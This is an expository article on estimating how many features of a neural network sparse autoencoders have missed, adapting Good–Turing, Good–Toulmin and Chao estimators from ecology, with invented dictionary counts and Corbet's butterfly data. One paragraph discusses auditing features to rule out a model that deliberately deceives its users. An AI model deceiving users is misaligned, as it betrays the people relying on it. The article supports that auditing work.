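# Estimating how many features of a neural network remain unseen from how often its known features fire

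## Features, latents and the problem of counting what has not been seen

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called activations, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, whether or not anyone has found it. Being written in French or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge could be a feature. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a simple two-layer network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active units. It produces a list of candidate features, sometimes millions long. Nobody has a complete list of features for any large model or knows how long one would be.

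Ecologists estimate how many species they have missed from how often they observed the ones they found, and linguists do the same with words. If many species appear exactly once in a sample, the sampled area probably contains many others that have not been seen. The same reasoning might apply to the features of a neural network, where the share of tokens on which a feature is active would correspond to a species' abundance.

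### Why features can outnumber dimensions

Researchers generally picture a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A layer with 4,096 numbers per token has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are almost at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can use these extra directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, an effect called superposition. This causes interference, because each active feature also looks like a faint activation of the features whose directions overlap with its own. Interference stays low if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely appear together. In one experiment, a network had to pass five features through two dimensions and then reconstruct them.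 When the features were dense, meaning active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, are stored as a single number, the first minus the second. A decoder that reads a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second errs only when both are present, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is about 99% at p = 0.01 but only 57% at p = 0.3.

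Geometry limits how many features a layer can carry, but only very loosely. One result that Shi and colleagues collect comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It shows that a layer can carry d features, with at most k active at once, if its number of dimensions is on the order of k log(d/k). For a fixed k, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The layer's size is therefore almost no guide to how many features it has, so any estimate has to come from observation.

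### How a sparse autoencoder is trained, and what firing means

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. Its first half, the encoder, takes the activation vector x and computes one number for each of its units:

f_i(x) = max(0, e_i · x + b_i)

The second half, the decoder, has a direction d_i for each unit. It scales each direction by f_i(x) and adds the results, together with a constant, to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the weights over many tokens to make the following sum small:

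‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, with a weight λ that the researcher sets, penalizes activity and drives most of the f_i to exactly zero on any one token. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version. Another common version, TopK, has no such penalty. It keeps the K largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, as explained in the primer in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026).

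Each unit of an SAE is a latent, and a latent fires on a token when its value is above zero. The share of tokens on which it fires is its firing frequency, p. The average number of latents active on one token is L0. Researchers also call the SAE a dictionary, and they choose its width, the number of latents, before training. Many researchers, including Templeton and colleagues, call the latents themselves "features". Counting features requires distinguishing them from latents, because a latent may match one feature, part of one, several, or none.

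Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, with widths of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. In all three, fewer than 300 latents fired on the average token, so the mean firing frequency in the widest was below one token in 100,000. They labelled as dead any latent that did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens; the others are alive. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. They explained that an SAE must be very large to recover all the relevant concepts because a model learns so many.

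The total number of features matters for one kind of safety argument. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model will never deliberately deceive its users by examining every feature and finding none that could drive such behaviour. Elhage and colleagues thought the ability to list all features would be a large step towards claims of this form, since it would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to look for. But the argument covers only the features on the list, and without an estimate of the total, a developer cannot tell whether its dictionary holds 95% of them or 1%. Shi and colleagues report that the team behind the Claude dictionaries expected them to fall orders of magnitude short of the total. Even a small remainder could be dangerous, because features that are active only in unusual circumstances are the easiest to miss and a plausible source of harmful behaviour.

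### Corbet's butterflies

Alexander Corbet, a British naturalist, caught butterflies in colonial Malaya for two years at the start of the 1940s. Back in England, he asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species a return expedition might find. This is the unseen-species problem, which *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) states in general form as predicting, from n draws, how many new kinds will appear in further draws.

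Corbet recorded how many species he had caught once, how many twice, and so on. He nearly missed the species he caught only once, so their number gives information about the species he never caught. For latents, the seen count S is the number of latents that fired at least once in the sample, and the frequency counts f1, f2 and f3 are the numbers that fired on exactly one, two and three tokens. A latent that fired once is called a singleton, and one that fired twice is called a doubleton.

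Each token is a draw, and the latents active on it correspond to the species observed in that draw. Each of Corbet's butterflies belonged to only one species, but many latents can be active on the same token. Ecologists collect similar data when they record which species are present in each trap, and they call it incidence data. Firing frequencies therefore add up to L0, the average number of latents active per token, which may be 64 or 300, whereas species proportions add up to 1.

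When each draw is a set, the species in it can also depend on one another. For example, a latent that responds to program code and one that responds to closing brackets will often fire on the same token. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) uses the usual model for such data, which assumes that each feature appears independently of the others in the same draw. Eriksson drops this assumption and requires only that no draw contain more than some fixed number of species. Some limit is necessary because, in his example, if every animal in a region lives in one cave, an explorer finds all of them or none, and no record of earlier finds helps to predict the next. A TopK dictionary meets the condition automatically, since at most K latents fire on a token. A dictionary with a penalty on activity keeps the average number of active latents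 low but has no comparable cap on the number per token.

Tokens, like Corbet's butterflies, are not independent draws. Eriksson notes that butterflies of one species cluster, so it is more plausible to treat days as independent than specimens. Neighbouring tokens also tend to activate the same latents. An article on Byzantine history will set off the same few latents hundreds of times, so a sample of 100,000 consecutive tokens holds much less information than one token from each of 100,000 documents.

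### Missing mass, new features and richness

"How much is missing?" can mean three things. Let p_j be the firing frequency of feature j, and consider only the features that have not appeared in the sample.

Missing mass is the expected number of unseen features that will fire on the next token, Σ p_j. In Corbet's setting, it is the probability that the next butterfly belongs to a new species. Ayed and colleagues point out that with incidence data it is instead an expected count, which can exceed 1.

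A forecast of how many new features will appear must state how much further text will be sampled. For m more tokens, the expected number of new features is Σ [1 − (1 − p_j)^m]. The extrapolation ratio, r = m/n, is the amount of further sampling divided by the amount already done. Corbet's question was about a second trip as long as the first, so r = 1.

Richness is the total number of features, seen and unseen. Every unseen feature adds one to it, however small its p_j.

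The forecast equals the missing mass when m = 1 and approaches the unseen part of the richness as m grows without limit. Eriksson contrasts the question "how much could one discover?" with "how much will we discover?".

The same missing mass can correspond to very different numbers of unseen features. After a sample of 100,000 tokens, a missing mass of 0.06 might consist of 6,000 unseen features, each with a frequency of one in 100,000, or of 600,000, each a hundred times rarer. Another 100,000 tokens would show about 3,800 new features in the first case and about 5,970 in the second. The second forecast is only about 57% higher than the first, although the unseen total is 100 times as large.

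Even careful work can compare an estimate of one quantity with the true value of another. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) use an example in which a language model answers the same question fifteen times. The answers fall into six distinct meanings, three of which occur once. So that the true values are known, they assume 21 further meanings, each with a probability of 1%. The missing mass is then 0.21, the richness is 27, and five more answers should bring 1.03 new meanings. An estimator of richness puts the number of unseen meanings at 2.25. They compare this with the 1.03 and find it too high, explaining that the estimator has a different target. That target is the 21 unseen meanings, which the estimator understates by a factor of about nine.

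### Unseen among what?

An estimate also needs a population. Three candidates are available for SAEs, and the frequency counts bear on each of them very differently.

A trained dictionary has a fixed number of latents, its width. The number still unseen after any sample is therefore the width minus S, the number seen, and no estimator is needed. Because the answer is known, this case is useful for testing estimators. A researcher can apply one to the counts without using the width, then compare the estimate with the true number.

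The features that a training method could find make up a larger population. Running the same method on the same data with different random starting weights (different seeds) produces different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that only 30% of latents were shared across seeds for dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B. TopK dictionaries depended more on the seed than those trained with a penalty on activity. A single dictionary is therefore a sample from what the method can produce. It is less clear how much the unshared latents matter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates the chance that a latent similar to a given one reappears in an independent run, and finds that the stable latents carry most of the signal relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The natural draw from this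 population is a training run, so the sample size depends little on the number of tokens in a test corpus.

The safety argument depends on the population of features in the model, which is also the hardest to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature and did not firmly commit to any. Shi and colleagues list "How many features does a model have?" among the field's open questions that need restating before anyone can answer them. The number of features that a layer can represent, the number that one decoder can read out together and the number that a network can compute with are all different. The width of a dictionary does not measure any of these, because it is a choice made in training.

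More text can only reveal more latents of the dictionary in use. A feature without a latent is never counted, however much text is used, so it adds nothing to f1 or f2 and is missing from any forecast based on them. Estimating the number of features in the model from one dictionary's counts therefore requires an assumption about how training determines which features receive latents, and this assumption is the source of most of the difficulty.

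### Existing applications and an invented example

Researchers have applied unseen-species methods to the outputs of language models. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked models 30,000 times for twenty mathematical theorems, discarded answers that reference sources did not confirm, merged duplicates and counted how often each theorem appeared. ChatGPT-4o named fewer distinct theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 (702 against 868) but had a higher estimated total (1,189 against 1,064). These totals are forecasts for 100 times as much further querying, which Li and colleagues use as a proxy for richness. No published study seems to have applied the standard estimators, such as Good–Turing and Chao's, to the firing counts of SAE latents. The calculations on latents in the following sections therefore illustrate the methods and are not based on measurements of a real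 model.

They share one set of numbers, which is invented:

| Count | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Width of the dictionary | 65,536 |
| Tokens in the sample, n | 100,000 |
| Average latents active per token, L0 | 64 |
| Latents seen at least once, S | 50,000 |
| Singletons, f1 | 6,000 |
| Doubletons, f2 | 3,500 |

The sample contains 6.4 million firings, 64 on each of 100,000 tokens. Averaged over the whole dictionary, a latent fires on one token in 1,024, or about 98 times in the sample. The singletons are 12% of the latents seen but account for fewer than one firing in a thousand, and the estimators get most of their information from them. Another 15,536 latents in the dictionary never fired. Some of them may be dead, and the rest fire too rarely to appear in a sample of this size.

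## Predicting how many new features more text will show: Good–Turing and Good–Toulmin

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the simplest estimator of missing mass while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. It divides the number of singletons by the sample size, f1/n. Gale and Sampson (1995), in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, apply it to 30,902 short stretches of recorded speech, sorted into types by their pattern of consonants and vowels. Exactly 120 types occurred once, so the estimate is 120/30,902, or about 0.0039. About 39 of the next 10,000 stretches should therefore belong to types that the sample lacks.

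### Why singletons measure what is missing

Suppose that tokens are independent draws and that a feature fires on a share p of them. It stays silent through n tokens with probability (1 − p)^n, and the next token then shows it with probability p. Adding this up over all features gives the expected missing mass:

Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^n

The same feature fires on exactly one of the n tokens with probability n p (1 − p)^(n−1), because the single firing can fall on any of them. The expected number of singletons is the sum of these probabilities, and dividing it by n gives

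Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^(n−1)

The two sums differ only in the exponent. On average, f1/n is exactly right for a sample one token shorter and too high for the actual sample by about 2f2/n², which is 0.0000007 in the invented example.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that f1/n is the first term of an alternating sum. The second term subtracts f2 divided by the number of pairs of tokens. The full sum has almost no bias, but they found it too variable to use. They searched related formulas for each sample and found estimators with about 80% of Good–Turing's squared error, so f1/n leaves only modest room for improvement.

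Ayed and colleagues also derive the formula using the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time and records what changes. Removing one token from the sample reduces the number of latents seen by the number that fired only on that token. Each singleton is lost in exactly one of the n removals, so the average loss is f1/n. Because the removed token was a random draw like any other, this average estimates how many new latents one more token would reveal.

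This reasoning doesn't require the frequencies to add up to 1, so it holds for latents as well as butterflies. It also works if features tend to fire together, because expected values add up whether or not the features are related. The invented sample has 6,000 singletons in 100,000 tokens, so we should expect 0.06 new latents on the next token, out of an average of 64 active latents.

The estimate gives only the product of the number of unseen latents and their average firing frequency. In the example, 15,536 latents are silent, so their average frequency must be 0.06/15,536, or about one token in 259,000. For the model's own features, both the number unseen and their average frequency are unknown.

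### How large the error can be

To bound the error, Ayed and colleagues do need their assumption that the features in a draw appear independently of one another. If the frequencies add up to at most W, the expected squared error of f1/n is at most

W²/n² + (2n + 1)W / (n(n + 1))

For a large sample, this bound is roughly 2W/n, where W corresponds to L0, which a researcher can measure. With W = 64 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.00128. Its square root is about 0.036, more than half of the estimate of 0.06. Ayed and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to W/n, so no other estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They explain the factor W by imagining W unrelated populations, each showing one species per draw on average. Estimating the combined missing mass then requires W separate estimates, whose squared errors add up.

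The worst case, however, arises when almost every firing comes from a latent that fires only once, which would produce millions of singletons instead of the 6,000 in the invented sample. Under the same independence assumption, the expected squared error for a particular set of counts is about (f1 + 2f2)/n². For the invented sample, this gives a typical error of 0.001, so the estimate of 0.06 would be quite precise.

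The estimate is less reliable for small samples. In an example by Vipulanandan and colleagues with fifteen answers from a language model, three singletons give an estimate of 0.20, close to the true 0.21. One singleton more or fewer would have changed it to 0.27 or 0.13. They propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 0.5 when singletons account for much of the sample's probability. This correction is hardly needed when there are thousands of singletons.

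### From the next token to the next hundred thousand

In 1956 Good and G. H. Toulmin extended the method to a further sample of any size. Write λ = np for the number of firings to expect from a feature in the first n tokens. When n is large and p is small, the chance of exactly i firings is close to e^(−λ) λ^i / i!, the Poisson formula. A feature counts as new if it is silent in the first n tokens and fires at least once in the next rn, where r is the extrapolation ratio. The probability of this is

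e^(−λ) (1 − e^(−rλ))

The expression in brackets equals an infinite sum:

rλ − (rλ)²/2! + (rλ)³/3! − …

Multiplying by e^(−λ) turns the first term into r times the chance of exactly one firing, the second into r² times the chance of exactly two, and so on. Adding these chances over all features gives the expected frequency counts. Replacing the expected counts with the observed ones produces the Good–Toulmin forecast:

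r f1 − r² f2 + r³ f3 − r⁴ f4 + …

For a single further token, r is 1/n and the first term is the Good–Turing estimate. For 10,000 more tokens in the invented example, r is 0.1. The first term adds 600 latents and the second subtracts 35. The third is one thousandth of f3, which can hardly add more than a few, so the forecast is about 567. For another 100,000 tokens, the later terms matter, and the example does not specify them. However, stopping the sum after one term overestimates the expected number of new latents, and stopping after two underestimates it, so doubling the sample should reveal between 2,500 and 6,000.

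Such a forecast can help in deciding which latents are dead. Templeton and colleagues used 10 million tokens for this, and the counts from those tokens could be used to estimate roughly how many of the latents that had not fired would fire in another 10 million.

For Corbet's second trip, r is 1, so the forecast is the number of species caught an odd number of times minus the number caught an even number of times. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) reprints his counts. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times, and the counts for five to fifteen catches were 29, 22, 20, 19, 20, 15, 12, 14, 6, 12 and 6. The odd counts add up to 255 and the even counts to 180, so two more years of trapping should have yielded about 75 new species. Eriksson gives a way to calculate a margin of error when each draw shows one species. At r = 1,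 the variance is about the number of species seen plus the forecast. The table covers 435 species, so the standard error is 23 or more. Up to r = 1, no other formula could do much better, because Eriksson also shows that Good–Toulmin's worst-case squared error is at most 1 + r times the smallest that any method can achieve.

### Latents that fire together

The Good–Toulmin forecast, like Good–Turing, is right on average even if latents are related, but the relations affect how far off a single forecast can be. Eriksson illustrates this with a collector of matching shoes. If the collector counts shoes instead of pairs, every frequency count doubles, and so do the forecast and its error, although the number of independent finds stays the same. Latents that always fire as a group would have the same effect.

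The size of a draw limits the damage. If no draw contains more than B species and r is at most 1, Eriksson proves that the expected squared error is no larger than

(B r(r + 1) − r) × (expected number seen) + (expected number of new ones)

For a TopK dictionary, B is K. If the invented dictionary is of this type with K = 64, the bound for a doubled sample corresponds to an error of about 2,500 latents, compared with about 230 if the latents are independent. The forecast is between 2,500 and 6,000, so under the worst kind of dependence the error would be about 40% to 100% of the forecast. Shorter forecasts are no more reliable. The forecast of 567 for 10,000 more tokens has an error of about 25 if the latents are independent and up to 590 if they are not.

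A dictionary trained with a penalty on activity has no built-in limit B on how many latents can fire on one token. If 1,000 could, the bound for a doubled sample would rise to about 10,000 latents, more than the forecast.

Real dictionaries presumably fall between independence and the worst case. Eriksson suggests counting the pairs of latents in recorded activations that first appear on the same token. If there are few such pairs compared with the number of latents discovered, dependence adds little to the error. The first token contributes 2,016 pairs when 64 latents are active, but later tokens seldom reveal more than one new latent. When dependence is strong, nobody yet has a satisfactory way to calculate the margin of error from the data.

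### Documents as the independent draws

Dependence between tokens is a more serious problem, because the derivations assume that tokens are independent. Suppose that a latent for Byzantine history fires on five tokens, all in one article. Good–Toulmin counts it in f5, as if it had fired on five separate occasions, even though the sample just happened to include one article on the subject.

The remedy is to treat documents as the draws, like days of trapping for butterflies. Then n is the number of documents and f1 is the number of latents that appear in exactly one document. Suppose the invented sample consists of 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. The 6,000 latents that fired once each appear in only one document, and so do latents that fired several times within a single document. If there are 3,000 of the second kind, f1 becomes 9,000 and the next document should bring 9,000/100 = 90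 new latents. The calculation with tokens gives at most 60. When the real draws are documents, counting tokens always makes the sample look more complete than it is.

But this correction cuts the sample from 100,000 draws to 100, and a few odd documents can supply many of the singletons. It also raises the maximum number of latents per draw from 64 to as many as 64,000, almost the width of the dictionary, which makes Eriksson's error bound useless. Taking one token from each of 100,000 documents avoids both problems, but it requires running the model on far more text than the sample contains, and the resulting forecast is for further tokens chosen in the same way.

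Gale and Sampson consider the independence assumption usually false for language but often harmless in a large and varied collection. Eriksson found that it was not harmless for messages from a social network, where estimators predicted well after he shuffled the messages but not in their true order. He suggests testing estimators by using the first part of a dataset to forecast the rest. This test would also suit a text corpus, provided that the researcher keeps the order in which new text would arrive. No estimator can predict a change of material, such as a switch from English prose to program code.

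### Beyond a doubled sample

Good–Toulmin becomes unreliable when the further sample is larger than the first. Each term contains a power of r, and above r = 1 these powers grow faster than the frequency counts fall. The table shows the running total of Corbet's sum for second trips of two and four years.

| Last count included | Species with that count | Running total, r = 1 | Running total, r = 2 |
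|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118 | 118 | 236 |
| 2 | 74 | 44 | −60 |
| 3 | 44 | 88 | 292 |
| 4 | 24 | 64 | −92 |
| 5 | 29 | 93 | 836 |
| 10 | 15 | 77 | −7,996 |
| 14 | 12 | 69 | −188,220 |
| 15 | 6 | 75 | 8,388 |

At r = 2, the forecast depends entirely on where the table stops. The formula is still unbiased, but only because enormous overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many hypothetical repetitions of the trip. Orlitsky and colleagues give the example of a population with two equally common species. If 100 draws show each species 50 times, there are no new species left to find, but the formula predicts about minus two quadrillion at r = 2.

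Stopping the sum early does not solve this, because for any cut-off there is some population in which most species appear about that many times, making the last term much larger than the rest. But the running totals alternate between too high and too low, so averaging over several cut-offs cancels much of the error. In this method, called smoothing, the forecaster picks a probability distribution for the cut-off and multiplies the i-th term by the probability that the cut-off is at least i.

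Orlitsky and colleagues recommend a binomial distribution, meaning the number of successes in a fixed number of trials, with a success probability of 2/(2 + r). For r = 2 and a collection of Corbet's size, their recipe amounts to counting the heads in five tosses of a fair coin. The first five terms get weights of 31/32, 26/32, 16/32, 6/32 and 1/32, and the later ones drop out:

229 − 241 + 176 − 72 + 29 = 121

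Four more years would bring about 121 new species, a believable figure next to the 75 for two years.

The statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted had arrived at a similar formula in 1976, when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew. They derived it from a classical technique for making alternating sums converge faster. Orlitsky and colleagues showed that the formula is also an average over cut-offs, with a success probability of 1/(1 + r), and gave the first proof of how well it performs. They tested their own version on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct. A fifth of the play (r = 4) was enough to estimate the number of distinct words in the whole. The results were similar whether they took words at random or read from the beginning.

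An estimator can give a good estimate in one test and still have an unreliable margin of error. Eriksson drew samples of about 1,000 words using the word frequencies of *Hamlet* and calculated intervals that should contain the true number of new words 95% of the time. Intervals from the smoothed estimator of Orlitsky and colleagues contained it 86% of the time at r = 2 and only 15% at r = 5. These intervals account for random variation but not for the bias that smoothing introduces, which dominates by r = 5. Eriksson's own estimator chooses the weights by minimizing a bound on the worst-case error. Its intervals contained the true number about 95% of the time at both values of r, but only 78% of the time at r = 5 for a population of 5,000 equally common species.

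### The log n limit

Orlitsky and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the population, any estimator's worst-case error shrinks towards zero as n grows only if r grows more slowly than log n. They measure this error as a share of the largest possible number of new species, which is one per further draw. Smoothed estimators can forecast up to the log n limit, within a constant factor.

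The proof relies on a known result about counting species. If every species has a frequency of at least 1/k, estimating the number of species requires about k/log k draws. A forecast that reached far enough ahead would also provide this estimate, so it requires at least as many draws. A sample of n draws therefore contains usable information only about species with frequencies down to roughly 1/(n log n). Two populations that differ only in much rarer species produce almost the same frequency counts, so no formula can distinguish them.

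For a billion tokens, the natural logarithm of n is about 21. This gives only the order of magnitude of the limit on r, and accuracy declines well before r reaches it. Polyanskiy and Wu (2021), in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation*, find that the best possible error for r above 1 is about n^(−1/(r+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With n at one billion, this is 0.1% of the maximum at r = 2, 3% at r = 5, 10% at r = 8 and 37% at r = 20. Forecasting from a billion tokens to a trillion would need an r of about 1,000. Collecting more text barely raises the limit, since the natural logarithm of a trillion is only about 28.

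These percentages are less reassuring than they look, because they are percentages of a very large maximum. With 64 active latents per token, two billion further tokens could in principle show 128 billion new ones, and 0.1% of that is 128 million. The invented dictionary has only 65,536 latents, so always predicting zero new ones would give an error of at most 65,536, far smaller than the guarantee allows. Both the guarantee and the limit concern populations that could contain billions of species. A model's features might be such a population, since nobody knows an upper bound on their number, but a dictionary is not, because its width is fixed. Forecasts further ahead need an assumption about the rare features, usually that their frequencies follow a power law.

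### Theorems known to language models

Li and colleagues recently used smoothing well beyond this range to estimate how many theorems a language model can name. Their samples contained up to 600,000 answers per model, which gives a logarithm of about 13, but they set r to 100. To check the method, they hid part of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions closely matched the truth, but the hidden part was never more than three times as large as the rest, so the check supports forecasts only up to r = 3.

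Li and colleagues chose r = 100 partly because the estimates level off at around r = 80, but the formula itself causes this levelling. They use Efron and Thisted's weights with six, eight or ten trials, and for a fixed number of trials the multiplier of each frequency count approaches a constant as r grows. With eight trials, the forecast approaches 8f1 − 28f2 + 56f3 − …, whatever the data. The estimates would therefore level off even if the model had infinitely many rarer theorems.

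Their results suggest that the estimates are unreliable when extrapolating this far. They counted items under a narrow and a broad definition, for example theorems alone and then all named mathematical results, including lemmas, laws and formulas. The broad total must be at least as large as the narrow one, but for DeepSeek-V3 the estimates are 241 theorems and only 203 mathematical results of all kinds. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, they are 515 and 478. For Mistral 7B, the estimates are 1,723 diseases affecting a specific part of the body and 1,276 diseases of all kinds. The estimates are reversed like this in three of the eighteen comparisons, although the numbers of items actually seen are in the right order in every case.

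## Chao's lower bounds on the total number

Every forecast so far has covered a stated amount of further text. Richness has no such limit. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao found that the rare counts nevertheless put a floor under the total. The number of unseen features should be at least about

f1² / (2 f2)

Ecologists add this to the seen count S and call the result Chao1.

### Where the inequality enters

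As before, λ = np is the number of firings to expect from a feature in the sample. Write f0 for the number of unseen features. Adding up the Poisson chances of no firing, one firing and two firings over all features gives the expected counts:

E(f0) = Σ e^(−λ)

E(f1) = Σ λ e^(−λ)

2 E(f2) = Σ λ² e^(−λ)

A researcher can observe f1 and f2 but not f0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality links the three. For any two lists of numbers a and b, it guarantees that (Σ ab)² is at most (Σ a²)(Σ b²). Setting a = e^(−λ/2) and b = λ e^(−λ/2) for each feature turns it into

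E(f1)² ≤ E(f0) × 2 E(f2)

Dividing both sides by 2 E(f2) gives the bound. The last step replaces the expected counts with the observed ones, which adds sampling error.

The amount lost in the inequality has a simple form. Among the features that stay silent, let v be the variance of λ divided by the square of its mean. Then

E(f0) = (1 + v) × E(f1)² / (2 E(f2))

Since v cannot be negative, the bound never exceeds the expected number of unseen features. They are equal only when v is zero, which requires every feature to have the same λ. Since v can be arbitrarily large, no multiple of the bound is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the expected number.

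Only the rare features have to meet the requirement of equal frequencies. A feature with λ = 20 has a chance of about one in 2.2 million of firing at most twice, so it contributes almost nothing to any of the three sums. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, therefore relax the condition to let frequent species differ by any amount, provided that the very rare ones are about equally frequent.

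When the rare features vary in how often they fire, the bound can fall far below the true number of unseen features. If 10,000 latents each have λ = 1, about 3,679 of them stay silent, and the bound equals that number. Adding 10,000 latents with λ = 0.1 brings 9,048 more silent latents, for a total of 12,727, but the bound rises only to 5,574 because few of the new latents fire even once.

Chao and Colwell also derive the bound from Good–Turing, which estimates the missing mass as f1/n. This mass is the number of unseen latents multiplied by their average firing frequency, so dividing it by that average would give the number of unseen latents. The average is unknown, but it should be no higher than the average for singletons, which Good–Turing estimates as 2f2/((n − 1) f1). Dividing by the singleton average therefore gives a lower bound.

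In the invented example, the singletons fire on average once in 85,700 tokens and the silent latents, as calculated earlier, once in 259,000. The silent latents are about three times rarer, so the bound will be about a third of the true value.

### The form for tokens

Chao1 was meant for butterflies, where each draw shows one species. Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture—Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, derived a version for animals that may or may not turn up on each of several trapping nights. The ecologists Robert Colwell and Jonathan Coddington later applied it to incidence data and named it Chao2. It replaces the Poisson formula with the exact binomial one, which adds a small-sample factor:

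(n − 1)/n × f1² / (2 f2)

Here n is the number of draws. The frequencies do not have to add up to 1, so the formula suits tokens with many active latents. The factor (n − 1)/n would be 0.8 for five trapping nights, but for 100,000 tokens it is 0.99999 and makes no practical difference.

When there are no doubletons, the formula would divide by zero. Chao and Colwell then use

(n − 1)/n × f1(f1 − 1)/2

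This form replaces f1² with f1(f1 − 1) and f2 with f2 + 1. With ten singletons, no doubletons and many draws, it gives 45 unseen species, compared with the 50 that the original formula would give if there were one doubleton. A researcher might need this form for a small dictionary in which nearly every latent fires often.

Chao and Colwell stress that the sampling units must be random and independent, even if the individuals within them are not. For text, this is another reason to sample by document rather than by token. In the earlier example with 100 documents, counting by document raised f1 from 6,000 to 9,000. If f2 stayed at 3,500, although in practice it would change too, the bound would be 0.99 × 9,000²/7,000, or about 11,460 unseen latents, more than twice the figure for tokens from the same text.

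### Butterflies and latents

Corbet caught 118 species once and 74 twice. The lower bound on the number of species he missed is 118²/(2 × 74), or about 94. The calculation does not use the species he caught three or more times.

The Good–Toulmin forecast for two more years of trapping was about 75 new species, which is below Chao's lower bound of 94 unseen species. The smoothed forecast for four more years was 121. If that forecast is roughly right, 94 is too low as an estimate of the number of missing species, because Corbet would have found more than that in four years, with rarer species still unseen.

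For the invented dictionary, the lower bound is 6,000²/7,000, or about 5,143 unseen latents, which is about a third of the silent latents. Adding the 50,000 seen latents gives a lower bound of about 55,143 on the total. This bound is correct, but it is about 10,393 below the dictionary's actual size of 65,536.

Some of the shortfall may be dead latents, meaning latents that never fire on any text. A dead latent has λ = 0 and adds nothing to f1 or f2, so no estimator based on these counts can detect it. If 5,000 of the silent latents were dead, 60,536 latents would be left to estimate, and the lower bound would be about 5,400 short of that.

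Chao and Colwell give a way to calculate how much more sampling it would take to find everything that the bound predicts, meaning that less than half a singleton is expected to remain. The further sample must be x times as large as the first, where x solves

2 f1 (1 + x) = exp(2 f2 x / f1)

For Corbet, x is about 5.9, or twelve more years of trapping. For the dictionary, it is about 10.1, or roughly a million more tokens. The calculation assumes that the true total equals the lower bound, and more data can test that assumption. If thousands of singletons remain after another million tokens, or if S has passed 55,143, the total is higher than the lower bound.

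### What the confidence interval covers

The bound depends on two random counts, so it comes with a margin of error. With q = f1/f2 and a large n, Chao's formula for the variance of the estimate is

V = f2 (q⁴/4 + q³ + q²/2)

For the invented dictionary, the square root of V is about 174 latents. The usual interval would extend 1.96 standard errors on either side, but in small samples its lower end can fall below the number of species already seen. Following a suggestion by the statistician Kenneth Burnham, Chao instead treated the logarithm of the number unseen as normally distributed. If U is the estimated number unseen, the 95% interval for it runs from U/R to U × R, where

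R = exp(1.96 √(log(1 + V/U²)))

This gives between 59 and 150 unseen butterfly species, and a total of between 54,813 and 55,496 latents.

The true width is about 60 standard errors above the estimate, even though the arithmetic is correct. The interval shows how much the lower bound would vary if the researcher drew another sample of 100,000 tokens, not how far the bound is below the true width. It also assumes that latents fire independently, so if they tend to fire in groups, it is too narrow even as a measure of sampling variation.

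More data can therefore make the interval less likely to contain the true number. Chao simulated a population of 200 animals, many of them very hard to catch. With five trapping nights, the estimates averaged 193 with a standard error of about 116, and 86% of the 95% intervals contained the true number. With ten nights, the estimates averaged 152 with a standard error of about 37, and only 74% of the intervals contained it, because they had narrowed around a number that was too low. With 100,000 tokens, this narrowing has gone much further.

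Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, proved that confidence intervals for the total number of species must be one-sided, so a researcher can put a valid confidence level on a lower bound but not on an upper bound. The sensible claim for the invented dictionary is that it has at least 54,860 latents, with 95% confidence under the independence assumption. The upper end of Chao's interval should not appear in a safety argument. Even a worst-case guarantee on the estimator's error needs an outside assumption. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* assumes that every species has a frequency of at least 1/k, for some fixed k.

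### Estimates from coverage

Other estimators try to get closer to the total, and they pay for this with stronger assumptions. One of the simplest, which Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, attribute to Darroch and Ratcliff, divides the seen count by the sample's coverage:

S / (1 − f1/n)

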